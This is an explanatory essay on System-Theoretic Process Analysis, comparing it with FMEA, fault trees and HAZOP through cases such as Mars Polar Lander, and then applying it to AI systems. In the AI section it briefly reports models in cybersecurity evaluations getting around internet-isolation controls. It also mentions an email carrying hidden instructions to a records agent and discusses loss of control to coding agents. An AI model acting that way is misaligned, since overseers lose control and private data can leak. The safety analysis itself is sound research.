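# System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA): its case against component-by-component hazard analysis, and its use on AI systems

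## What hazard analysis does, and how STPA differs from older methods

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a type of hazard analysis, a method for finding out how a system could cause harm, ideally before it is fully built. Analysts using older methods mostly trace harm to a faulty part, such as a stuck valve or a relay welded shut. Analysts using STPA trace it to commands and decisions that could be unsafe, whether or not any part has broken.

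STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed in the early 2000s. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) explains the model at length. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) is the working reference for carrying out an analysis.

### From a hazard to a requirement to a test

A hazard analysis gives people reasons for deciding what to change in a design or procedure. A U.S. Department of Energy handbook (2004) describes the routine for contractors who handle highly hazardous chemicals. A team examines the process before startup, with at least one member who knows the method and at least one who has experience with the process. The team records the hazards, the accident scenarios and a list of action items. When managers approve the report, they commit to carrying out every item,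 and the department advises giving each one a responsible person and a completion date. A team must update the whole analysis at least every five years. Contractors may choose among several methods, including the three older ones described below, or use "an appropriate equivalent methodology". STPA is not on the list, so a contractor who preferred it would have to argue that it counts as an equivalent.

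Leveson and Thomas give the example of a metal tank that corrodes when moisture gets in. The corrosion weakens the metal, and at a certain operating pressure the tank ruptures and throws fragments at nearby people or objects. Knowing this protects people only once someone turns it into a requirement, meaning a statement of what the system must do that is specific enough to build to and to check.

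No single supplier can meet the requirement "the tank must not rupture", so engineers divide it into smaller requirements, a process called requirements decomposition. The tank maker might get a minimum wall thickness, the valve maker a pressure at which the relief valve must open, the programmers a pressure at which the software must stop the pump, and the maintenance department a duty to measure the wall every year. NASA treats identifying, decomposing and allocating requirements across every level of the work as a standing part of managing any project.

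After a few rounds of this, a large project has thousands of requirements, and hardly anyone remembers why the relief valve has to open at that particular pressure. Engineers therefore record links between items, a practice called traceability. NASA defines bidirectional traceability as the ability to trace any requirement up to its parent and down to the children allocated from it. Its guidance for software projects extends the links to design, code and test cases, so engineers can find requirements that have no test case and trace a failed test back to the requirement it checks. If the plant's owner later wants to run the tank at a higher pressure, engineers can use the links to find which requirements depended on the old figure instead of starting over.

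Engineers often draw the whole process as a V. The left arm runs down from the concept through requirements and architecture to detailed design, and the right arm runs up through integration and testing to manufacture and operation. Leveson warns against taking the picture too literally, since real projects jump back and forth and well-run ones start testing early. In an STPA, the links begin above the requirements, with the losses and hazards the requirements are meant to prevent.

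A complete set of links is evidence only that every written requirement has a test. Whether anybody wrote down the right requirements depends on the hazard analysis, and so on the method used for it.

### Three older methods on one tank

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from a system's parts. The analyst lists the components and the ways each could fail, called failure modes, then records the causes of each failure mode and its effect on the system. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, traces the procedure to American weapons work in 1949 and gives a sample row for a water tank, with a leak as the failure mode, corrosion as the cause and lost water as the effect. The row also includes a severity (catastrophic), a probability (very low) and a resulting criticality (high). With these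 rankings, the method is called FMECA. For the rupturing tank, the analyst would add another row, with rupture as the failure mode and flying fragments as the effect.

Separating failure modes can greatly change the estimated probability of system failure. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) gives the example of two amplifiers wired in parallel, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. If any failure of either amplifier brought the system down, the system's failure probability would be at most 2 in 1,000. But 90% of the failures leave the other amplifier working. Only the remaining 10% bring the system down on their own, so the probability of system failure from a single amplifier failure falls to 2 in 10,000.

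FMEA considers one failure at a time, so it is poorly suited to the tank, which ruptures when weak metal and pressure combine. Fault tree analysis (FTA) handles combinations of causes. Bell Laboratories developed it in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, to find which sets of failures could lead to an accidental launch. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works backward to its causes, joining them with AND if all must occur and OR if one is enough. For the tank, "rupture" sits above an AND, with "weakened metal" and "operating pressure too high for the weakened metal" beneath it. Corrosion goes under weakened metal, and moisture under corrosion.

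Thomas reproduces a slightly richer tree from the original Bell study, for a hot water tank with a relief valve. The tank ruptures if the relief valve fails to lift (A) and the heating also fails to shut off, either because the temperature device does not actuate the controller (B), or because the controller does not actuate the gas valve (C), or because the gas valve does not close (D). In the algebra of fault trees, where a dot means AND and a plus means OR,

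rupture = A · (B + C + D) = A·B + A·C + A·D.

Each product on the right is a minimal cut set, a combination of failures just sufficient to cause the top event. The relief valve appears in all three, so it deserves the most attention. If each of the four failures had a probability of 1 in 1,000 and they were independent, the rupture would have a probability of about 3 in a million. That figure depends heavily on independence, and if the same damp corrodes both the relief valve and the gas valve, the true probability could be far higher.

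Fault trees can also include command faults, in which a component works properly but receives a wrong signal. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a tank that ruptures if its pump runs for more than 60 seconds. One possible cause is a relay that stays closed, either because its contacts have welded together or because it is still receiving current that should have stopped. The second case is a command fault. The analyst then traces the signal upstream, and in their simplified tree every branch ends at a component that has failed.

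In the third method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team sits down with the drawings and works through a list of prompts. Rausand (2005), in *HAZOP*, dates its beginnings to the chemical company ICI in 1963. The team divides the plant into sections, picks a point in one of them (a "node"), and states the design intent, which is how the process ought to behave there. It then combines a parameter such as flow or pressure with each of a set of guide words. The usual ones are no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. Suppose the tank should hold dry gas at a fixed pressure. "More" with "pressure" gives overpressure. "As well as" with "composition" gives gas plus something that should not be there, and somebody on the team will probably mention water. For each deviation the team records causes, consequences, existing safeguards and who must do what about it. The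 current standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), still builds the study on guide words. (The IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission.)

All three methods would find the hazard in the damp tank and show engineers where to break the chain of events, perhaps with a coating against corrosion, thicker metal, a relief valve or a wall around the tank. Leveson and Thomas accept that the assumptions behind the older methods hold, or nearly hold, for the electromechanical equipment that engineers used to build. But they think that in systems full of software, harm often comes from interactions between parts that all work as specified, so analysing the parts separately and combining the results will miss it.

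Vesely and colleagues, working in the older tradition, warned in 1981 that subsystems, once joined, may show failure modes that are "not at all obvious" from the separate parts. IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018) applies to software, human action and interfaces as well as hardware, but an FMEA analyst still looks for ways of failing to perform a function. HAZOP has a similar limit because its analysts look for deviations from the design intent, and the intent itself may be wrong.

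### Accidents as failures of control

In STAMP, an accident happens when nothing adequately enforces a system's safety constraints, which are the conditions it must satisfy to prevent hazards. Enforcement can fail because a component breaks, but also because a requirement is flawed, a program is badly designed, two parts interact in a way nobody planned, or a person acts sensibly on wrong information. Leveson and Thomas therefore treat the chain-of-failures model as a subset of STAMP.

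For the tank, the constraint is that the pressure must stay below what the wall can bear in its present state. The pump's controller, the relief valve, the inspector who measures the wall, and the manager who decides how often to inspect it all help enforce that constraint. Suppose the inspector finds thin metal and files a report that never reaches the operator, who then raises the pressure to a level the manual allows. The corrosion is still part of the explanation, and a fault tree would include it. But an investigator using STAMP would also ask why the operator's information about the tank was out of date, and the remedy might be to change who receives inspection reports.

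Leveson uses "control" broadly, to include interlocks, maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance and even workplace culture, but she does not mean military-style obedience. The idea comes from systems theory, which engineers first used on the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, and STPA is a procedure built on those assumptions for analysing hazards before an accident. A related method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), is for investigating accidents afterwards.

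STPA's basic unit is the control loop, which the handbook illustrates with a thermostat. The thermostat is the controller, and the air in the room is the "controlled process". Switching the heating on or off is a control action, and the temperature reading that comes back is feedback. The controller uses feedback to update its process model, which is its representation of the controlled process. In a thermostat, this may be a single stored number, perhaps with some information about the weather outside; in a person, psychologists call it a mental model. The controller also needs a rule for choosing an action based on the model, such as "heat if below 19 degrees".

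In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, be able to find out what state the process is in, and have a model of the process. If any of these conditions is not met, the controller cannot control the process, even if every device is working.

A thermostat on a wall next to a fireplace can let the pipes upstairs freeze even when its sensor is accurate, its wiring is sound and its program runs as written. The sensor correctly reads the wall's temperature as 23 degrees, so the process model represents the whole house as warm and the thermostat leaves the heating off. An FMEA of the thermostat's parts would have no obvious row for this. A HAZOP team might well find it under "less temperature" if it chose the upstairs pipes as its node, so the older methods can catch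 the problem, depending on where the team looks. In STPA, analysts look for gaps between the process model and the real house as a standard part of the method.

Real systems have many such loops, often stacked, with a manager directing an operator who directs a program that directs a machine. STPA takes the analyst through them in four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis, by naming the losses to prevent, the boundary of the system and the hazards that could lead to those losses.
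2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs what, with commands going down and feedback going up.
3. Go through the control actions and identify the unsafe ones, meaning those that would lead to a hazard if a controller gave them, or withheld them, in a particular context.
4. Write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a safe one would not be carried out.

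STPA returns to component failures in its fourth step, where a dead sensor or a stuck valve is one possible reason among others for unsafe control. Thomas estimates that learning to apply the steps competently to a real system takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction.

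## The argument that checking parts separately misses hazards

Engineers can work out some properties of a system from its parts alone. For example, they can find a machine's weight by weighing its parts and adding up the results. Leveson and Thomas give this example and argue that safety is different because it is emergent, meaning that it depends on how the parts interact as well as on the parts themselves.

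Older hazard analyses rely on decomposition, in which engineers divide a system into components, or an accident into events, then study the pieces and combine the results. STPA's proponents argue that this gives the right answer only if the pieces meet certain conditions, which software and people break. In a system with much of either, they say, the combined result can leave out hazards that arise from interactions between the pieces.

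### Four conditions for adding up the parts

Leveson and Thomas list the conditions as follows:

- Each part operates independently. In a chain of events, each event depends only on its immediate neighbours.
- Each part behaves the same on its own as it does in the whole system.
- There are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions.
- Analysts can examine the interactions in pairs and combine the results into a single value.

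Engineers often try to achieve independence by duplicating a part, so that a spare takes over when the original breaks. This helps little with software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Writing two different versions can introduce new problems. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes a NASA experimental aircraft that flew with two versions of its control software. Every software problem in flight testing came from the extra code that managed the two versions, while the control software itself worked perfectly. Operators can also make failures dependent. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators who did not know that steam was forming in the core switched off both the primary loop pumps and the emergency cooling pumps. Thomas points out that these were not independent failures.

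Parts can also behave differently as part of a larger system. In Washington State, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device worked well on land, but it disabled every one of those cars during crossings on the state's ferries, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas give an example involving pilots at the University of Graz, where the pedals in a flight simulator keep breaking although identical pedals in the real aircraft do not. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, and pilots who feel the dip ease off the brakes. The simulator's software leaves out the dip, so pilots press harder and for longer. Testing the pedals on their own would reveal no fault.

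Control software exists to run feedback loops, and organisations have slower ones. Thomas describes one in which a low accident rate makes managers complacent, so they cut budgets and oversight, and the accident rate rises. A fault tree runs in one direction, from causes up to the top event, so it cannot easily represent an effect that alters its own cause.

Checking interactions in pairs can miss a hazard that arises only when three factors combine. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who, following a test plan, aimed at a colleague's aircraft ahead and fired a dummy missile. The software's designers had programmed it to substitute another missile if the selected one was in a bad position. An antenna was between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Aiming a dummy missile at a colleague is harmless, and substituting missiles is useful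 in combat, but the combination of the test plan, the software and the antenna's position was dangerous.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Reliability is the probability that something does what its specification requires for a given time. If a system needs three parts that fail independently, each with a reliability of 0.999, the reliability of the whole is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.997. At least one part will therefore fail in about 3 missions out of 1,000.

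The probability of a loss has two components, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(loss) = P(loss | some part fails) × 0.003 + P(loss | every part works) × 0.997.

An engineer who treats 0.997, the probability that every part works, as a measure of safety assumes that losses happen only when a part fails. Suppose instead that any part failure causes a loss, and that a design flaw also causes a loss in 2% of the missions in which every part works. The total probability of a loss is then about 2.3%. Making each part ten times less likely to fail reduces the total only to about 2.0%.

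The 2% is invented, and nobody on a real project would know the figure. Thomas doubts that estimating it would help much. Engineers can fix a requirement once they know it is flawed, so a probability would only reflect their lack of knowledge.

Some component failures are also harmless. Old railway signals had a weighted arm that dropped to "stop" if the control cable broke, so a weak cable made the signal unreliable and the trains late but did not make them crash. Leveson concludes in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Thomas illustrates this with two overlapping circles, one for scenarios that involve a failure and one for unsafe scenarios. An FMEA analyst considers only the first circle, and so spends effort on harmless failures and misses unsafe scenarios in which nothing fails.

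### Mars Polar Lander

The standard example of a loss in which every part worked is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. To save money, the project had decided not to send data during the descent, so investigators had no record of it. A review board appointed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the programme for NASA, concluded in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the descent engines had probably shut down too early. The board could not rule out other causes but had "little doubt" about this one.

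The lander unfolded its three legs at about 1,500 metres, while still hanging from its parachute. A magnetic sensor in each leg was meant to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software was designed to cut them as soon as any leg touched. But the jolt of unfolding could also trip the sensors. In most tests, this false signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds.

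The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always count, one shorter than 10 never would, and anything between depended on timing. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a sister lander in Mars-like conditions. The longest false signals in the two tests lasted 26.5 and 25 milliseconds, so the engines would have shut down early both times.

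As a safeguard, the system requirements barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height engineers later changed to 40 metres. The software also had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, because sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused trouble on other missions. When engineers wrote the software specification from these requirements, they included everything relevant except the sentence about 12 metres. The programmers therefore had no instruction to ignore the early readings.

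JPL reconstructed the likely sequence:

1. At 1,500 metres a leg unfolds, its sensor gives two positive readings, and the software stores "touchdown" for that leg.
2. The false signal ends. The sensor now correctly reads "no contact", but no line of code resets the stored value.
3. At 40 metres the software checks for faulty sensors, meaning any that still read "contact". It finds none and marks them all as good.
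4. The stored value is "touchdown", the sensor is good and the lander has reached 40 metres. The software shuts down the engines.

The lander, descending at 13 metres per second, would have fallen the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour). Adding one line of code to reset the stored value prevents this, and engineers put that line into the software for the 2001 lander.

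Earlier tests had nearly exposed the fault. A mechanical test on 16 June 1997 produced the false signal, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the review of the touchdown code two weeks later. In June 1998 a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were miswired and the software received no signal. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but they did not repeat the unfolding. The team had also tested the software with a sensor stuck on, the failure mode an FMEA analyst would list first, and the software had correctly ignored that sensor. A test engineer working on the 2001 lander finally exposed the error by pressing a touchdown button too soon and letting go. To the engineer's surprise, the engines shut down anyway.

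Leveson's 2004 paper presents the loss of Mars Polar Lander as one in which the components satisfied their specified requirements. That is fair if "requirements" means the software specification. But the system requirements, one level up, still contained the sentence about 12 metres, and the software did not comply with it. An engineer tracing requirements in both directions would have found a system requirement with no corresponding software requirement. So the loss was partly due to engineers decomposing requirements carelessly. But JPL also found that the missing sentence did not mention the false signals it was meant to protect against, so even programmers who had received it might not have known what they were guarding against.

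### The "flaps extended" signal

In the lander's case, a requirement was missing. Leveson and Thomas take another example from Gregg Bartley and Barbara Lingberg of the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, in which all the paperwork can be correct.

On many modern aircraft, functions from different manufacturers exchange data over a shared network. Engineers describe each signal in an interface control document, which covers its format, timing and error handling but not the logic that produces it. One such signal is a yes-or-no value called "flaps extended". Flaps are surfaces on the trailing edge of the wing that pilots extend for takeoff and landing, using a lever with notched positions. The signal could have any of four meanings:

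| "Flaps extended" means that | After the pilot moves the lever, it becomes true | If the hydraulics have failed |
|---|---|---|
| both flaps have reached position 1 or beyond | after 5 to 10 seconds | it stays false |
| both flaps have left the "up" position | almost as soon as they move | it stays false |
| the lever is at position 1 or beyond | when the lever gets there | it becomes true although the flaps have not moved |
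| the lever has left the "up" position | at once | it becomes true although the flaps have not moved |

Suppose that late in development the flap engineers fix a problem with an alert by calculating the signal from the position of the lever instead of the flaps. The signal's name, format and timing requirements stay the same, so nobody has to change the interface document or tell the engineers who use the signal elsewhere in the aircraft. A function that depends on the flaps being out can now receive "true" while they are retracted. Bartley and Lingberg conclude that the people who designed the receiving functions have to judge the effect of such a change, because the flap engineers cannot do so by themselves.

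Leveson and Thomas conclude from cases like these that decompositional analysis "cannot identify" accident causes such as human error, flawed software requirements and flawed system designs. This conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is that analysts using failure-based methods look for the wrong causes. The second is that a system can be unsafe even when every part meets its requirements. The third, and strongest, is that no method based on decomposition could do better.

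### Whether failure-based methods look for the wrong causes

Leveson's 2004 paper makes this case with an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot asked for clearance to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer. The navigation chart used R for Rozo, but in the computer R selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the link between the request and the typing, including a rushed crew, a mismatch between the chart and the computer, poor training and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Any one of them is enough to complete the chain of events, so an analyst can stop at "pilot error" with very little idea of what to change.

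Fault trees can include events in which nothing breaks, because analysts choose what goes in the boxes. Thomas reproduces part of a published fault tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system that has a box for an air traffic controller who mistakes a real alert for a false alarm, and another for an encounter "beyond conflict alert capabilities". Thomas objects that the tree has no box for an alert that appears on the screen and goes unnoticed, and that it leaves "computer systems fail" unexplored. These are real gaps, but an analyst could fill them and still use a fault tree.

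The criticism applies even less well to HAZOP, whose analysts start from deviations rather than failures, as Leveson and Thomas acknowledge. A HAZOP team that chose the lander's touchdown signal as its node and applied the guide word "as well as" might have asked what besides touchdown could produce the signal.

Mars Polar Lander is the most awkward case for this argument because, according to JPL, a fault tree for its descent included the probable cause of its loss, a premature touchdown signal. JPL had assembled more than 50 senior experts to build the tree after NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, described the software's design and testing, which left the experts with no concerns. They issued their final report on 1 December, two days before the landing.

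After the loss, a fault tree also led reviewers to a different software error. The lander's software was supposed to switch to a backup receiver if it heard no commands from Earth for a set time. But after landing, it would start that countdown only once a command had arrived, so if the receiver had failed before then, the software would never switch to the backup. JPL reports that code reviews and tests had all missed this error, and it recommended that future projects consider building fault trees before planning their tests. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) that no attempt to extend the traditional techniques to factors like software has succeeded in practice.

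The experts wrote "premature touchdown signal" in a fault-tree box but did not find the stored value that never resets. The rules for drawing a fault tree would not have prompted them to ask what the software kept in memory between 1,500 metres and 40. An STPA analyst must ask how a controller's process model could show "landed" when the lander has not landed, which is a much better question for finding this fault. However, an STPA team could have put the question to the contractor and accepted the same reassuring answer.

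Rising and Leveson (2018), in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, write that analysts usually leave software out of fault trees. They also cite an estimate that engineers make 70% to 80% of safety-related design decisions during concept development, before anyone draws a fault tree. The claim about wrong causes therefore holds as a criticism of what these methods encourage people to look for and when, but not of what a determined analyst can find with them. The comparative trials discussed later address how often STPA teams find more in practice.

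### Whether the parts can pass while the whole is unsafe

A landing on a very wet runway is a cleaner example than Mars Polar Lander because the aircraft's software did what its designers intended and no text had been dropped from a specification. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the ground but are dangerous in the air, so engineers program the software to keep them locked until the aircraft has landed. The software detects a landing partly from the weight on the wheels and how fast they are spinning. In the case Leveson and Thomas describe, the wheels skimmed along the water and the conditions for detecting a landing were not met. The reversers stayed locked when the pilots tried to use them, and the aircraft overran the runway and hit a small hill.

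A similar accident happened in Moscow in 2012, when a Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind. The pilots expected the thrust reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. But the reversers stayed locked, so the power pushed the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

Aviation engineers have a serious reply to this argument, because they start from the whole aircraft rather than its components. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) compares STPA with ARP4754A, widely used guidelines for developing aircraft. Under these guidelines, engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. Before anyone has chosen a valve or a switch, they ask, for example, what would happen if the aircraft could not slow down on the ground, or if the reversers deployed in flight. Later they carry out a common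 cause analysis to check whether supposedly independent parts really are independent. This includes zonal analysis, which covers equipment installed close together, where a single leak or fire could disable several items, and common mode analysis, which covers shared weaknesses such as identical software. The guidelines also state that "increased complexity yields increased possibilities for errors", particularly in functions that several systems perform jointly. Rising and Leveson concede that analysts can apply FMECA, the ranked version of FMEA, to functions rather than hardware early in a design, although they add that few do so in time to guide the design.

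Aviation engineers do consider the whole system, and they don't simply assume independence. But Stoll points out that an analysis built on random failures also depends on the design being safe when every component works as intended. Common cause analysis checks independence, but the reversers would have stayed locked on that wet runway even if the switches had been perfectly independent.

The claim that parts can pass while the whole is unsafe therefore survives, and comfortably. One genuine case is enough to establish it, and people on both sides accept that such cases exist. In logical terms, suppose the parts have requirements R1, R2 and R3, the surroundings satisfy some assumptions E, and S stands for "the system is safe". Evidence that each part meets its requirement tells engineers that the system is safe only if they have also shown that

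R1 and R2 and R3 and E together imply S.

Nobody can show this by testing the parts one at a time. E may also include conditions that nobody wrote down, such as a runway dry enough for the wheels to spin.

### Whether any method that starts from parts could do better

Computer scientists have worked since the early 1980s on ways to prove exactly that kind of implication from separate analyses of the parts. The approach is called assume-guarantee reasoning, or contract-based verification. Each part gets a contract stating what it guarantees, provided that certain assumptions about everything around it are true. In its simplest form, for two parts M1 and M2, the rule is:

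- If assumption A holds, M1 guarantees G.
- M2 guarantees A.
- Therefore M1 and M2 together guarantee G.

The rule is sound, meaning that if the two premises are true, the conclusion is too. Two parts can also rely on each other, as in a feedback loop, but the proof then needs an extra step to show that neither can be the first to break its guarantee.

In the lander's case, M1 is the touchdown software and M2 is the legs with their sensors. G is "the engines do not shut down before touchdown". To prove G, an engineer has to assume A, that no sensor reads "contact" twice in a row before touchdown. The leg tests show that A is false, so the proof fails and the engineer knows which assumption is to blame. The engineer would not need to know about the false signals beforehand. A model checker, a program that searches through the possible sequences of inputs, could start with no assumption and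 find the sequence that leads to early shutdown: a sensor gives two positive readings, then none, and the engines shut down when the lander reaches 40 metres.

Contracts also help catch the flap problem. If the flap system's contract guarantees that "flaps extended" means both flaps have reached position 1, calculating that signal from the lever's position breaks the guarantee. The flap engineers can see this without knowing who uses the signal, but they would need those users to tell them how much the breach matters.

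This is enough to refute the claim that no method based on decomposition could do better. Leveson and Thomas present their four conditions as requirements for "simple composition", in which an analyst studies the parts separately and combines the results into a system value. That describes adding up weights or multiplying reliabilities. But parts under contract may depend on one another, behave differently in different surroundings and form feedback loops, as long as the contracts cover such behavior. The argument therefore goes too far in ruling out every way of reasoning from parts to a whole.

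A proof that uses contracts holds only if its assumptions are true, and someone has to check them against real landing-gear legs and runways. Engineers have no guarantees about pilots that they can use in a proof, and machine-learned parts pose a related problem because it may be unclear what they guarantee. Most importantly, the rule does not supply G. An engineer could prove that the reversers never deploy in the air and still omit the requirement that they deploy on a wet runway. To know that both properties matter, someone must first do a hazard analysis, asking how the aircraft as a whole could come to harm.

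STPA also divides the problem. Analysts break the system into control loops, then examine the control actions one by one. Leveson and Thomas define a system as something people can separate into components, provided they keep track of the relationships between them. STPA differs from component-by-component analysis in that analysts start from losses to the whole system, judge each control action in a particular context, and record each controller's model of the process it controls and where its information comes from. Leveson's 2026 paper presents the new approach as extending the old assumptions about failure rather than discarding them, which is more defensible than rejecting decomposition altogether.

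It also means that STPA can miss a hazard when the analysts' diagram is incomplete. If the diagram for the lander showed the touchdown sensors responding only to the ground, it would omit the jolt from the unfolding legs, and the analysis quite possibly would too.

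## Whether the argument holds for AI models and their evaluations

To use contracts between a system's parts to prove the system safe, engineers need a guarantee for every part. They can write one for touchdown software because programmers wrote its rules and other people can read them. A guarantee is harder to write for a machine-learning model. Its developers choose a structure, data and a score to improve, and a training program then adjusts the model's numerical parameters, sometimes billions of them, until the score is good. Nobody writes the rules that the parameters encode. So although the argument against every kind of decomposition fails for ordinary software, it may come close to holding in practice for AI models.

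### Why a trained model fits decomposition badly

Suppose a company requires that its chatbot not help anyone build a weapon. Managers can assign part of this requirement to the people who screen accounts and part to the programmers of a filter. They give the model a set of training examples and a score, neither of which specifies what it must do with a request that nobody thought of. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI and points out that a score combines many dangerous situations into one function without specifying any of them. Training can make a bad output rarer but can't rule it out.

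Leveson traces nearly all serious software accidents to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Dobbe sees large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots, as the clearest case of AI software without proper requirements, and calls them "unsafe by design". But the lack of proper requirements does not establish that LLMs are unsafe. It means nobody can show that a model meets adequate requirements, but the model may still be harmless in a particular use.

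A model's behaviour also depends on its inputs and surroundings. The same LLM can answer the same question differently after different instructions or a longer conversation, and a model that only writes text can delete files once somebody connects it to a command line. Dobbe gives an older example from driving. In 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. US investigators found that the automation was neither designed nor able to identify a crossing truck, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Neither finding describes a part that broke, but each weakness made the other much more dangerous.

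Finally, a model's outputs can change the data it later receives. Dobbe gives the example of predictive policing, in which a model forecasts where crime will occur. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police spend 60% of their patrol time in one of them. About 60% of arrests will happen in that district, so a model trained on arrest records will recommend sending 60% of patrols there. Next year's arrests will match the forecast, and the developers may conclude that the model is accurate. Dobbe adds that correcting the model's outputs for bias does not solve the problem if officers' discretion still produces more arrests in some neighbourhoods and those arrests become training data.

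In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) argue that most existing methods for analysing AI harms work "in silos". One team checks whether a dataset represents everyone, another studies how heavily people rely on an AI assistant, and nobody connects the findings. They consider safety work on the model itself important but insufficient. They also warn against treating all AI alike, since a simple linear model is much easier to inspect than a generative one. An engineer can read every coefficient in a small linear model and say exactly what it will output, but the policing loop would run the same way if the forecasts came from such a model.

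### What an evaluation can establish

Much of what developers know about a model's dangers comes from evaluations, in which they give the model tasks and record what it does. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, such as break into a test server, while a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do. Both are component tests, because evaluators take the model out of the product, may give it tools, and measure it in an artificial setting. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which sets out priorities for AI safety research, lists dangerous-capability assessment and system safety assessment as separate kinds of work.

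If a model breaks into the server once in 20 attempts, it has the capability, and anyone who deploys it with similar tools should plan for that. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because it might have succeeded with better tools, more time or a cleverer prompt. Still, if evaluators try hard and the model makes no progress, analysts have a reason to spend less effort on scenarios that depend on that capability.

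Claims about what a model will never do need much more support. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on evidence for safety claims, gives the example of a charity whose AI agent reads donor records and sends emails. In 10,000 tests, the agent never discloses confidential information. Someone might report this result as any of four claims: that no leak occurred in those tests, that the model passed its evaluation, that the system will not leak in deployment, or that it cannot leak.

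Statistics help with the claim about deployment, up to a point. If the tests are independent and resemble real requests, 10,000 clean results give 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 3 in 10,000, since

(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05.

A charity that handles 1,000 requests a day could therefore still have a leak every three or four days. The bound also doesn't cover types of request missing from the tests, such as an incoming email with hidden instructions for the agent. To support the claim that the agent *cannot* disclose a record, the charity would need a safeguard outside the model, such as a database permission that stops the agent from reading the record.

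The tests may not even be independent of each other. In *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, Autio (2026) describes how OpenAI models in cybersecurity evaluations got around controls isolating them from the internet and shared discoveries across supposedly independent runs.

Evaluations can also be part of an STPA. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) treats evaluations during training as sensors that give feedback to the people deciding whether to continue. An analyst would then ask whether the results arrive before the decision, whether the person who receives them has the authority to stop the training, and how the results could be wrong, none of which can be determined from a score alone.

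### Reasons for setting the older methods aside

Koessler and Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They thought fault trees might be too simple on their own for catastrophic risks from AI, because a tree reduces causes to yes-or-no events in straight chains. A real catastrophe could also involve economic pressure, politics and interactions between them. They included STPA although the risk assessment standard they started from does not list it. In its favour they cite Dobbe and the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who argued in 2023 that STPA suits AI better because the risks are both technically and socially complex. That argument rests on the nature of the risks rather than on trial results, and Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that people still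 dispute STPA's advantage over more established techniques.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) gives more specific reasons. It studies AI agents that write code inside the company that develops them. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm.

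Carlucci and colleagues' most convincing argument is against quantitative risk models. These models require an analyst to divide a threat into steps, estimate a probability for each and combine them. This is feasible for cyberattacks, where analysts have a standard catalogue of attack techniques and decades of data on real attackers. For loss of control, Carlucci and colleagues find no established way to divide the path into steps, no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate, and no propensity evaluations mature enough to supply the numbers. The errors would also multiply. If a path has three steps and each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the final figure could be 1,000 times too high or too low.

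They reject fault trees, event trees (which branch forward from a starting event) and bow-tie analysis. A bow-tie diagram puts an unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and controls in between. Their first objection is that these methods trace harm to the failure of individual parts, but that is too sweeping a claim about fault trees, as the collision-avoidance example showed. Their second is that the methods assume an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. For example, if reviewers approve a little more AI-written code each month and read it a little less carefully, there may be no particular day on which they lose control.

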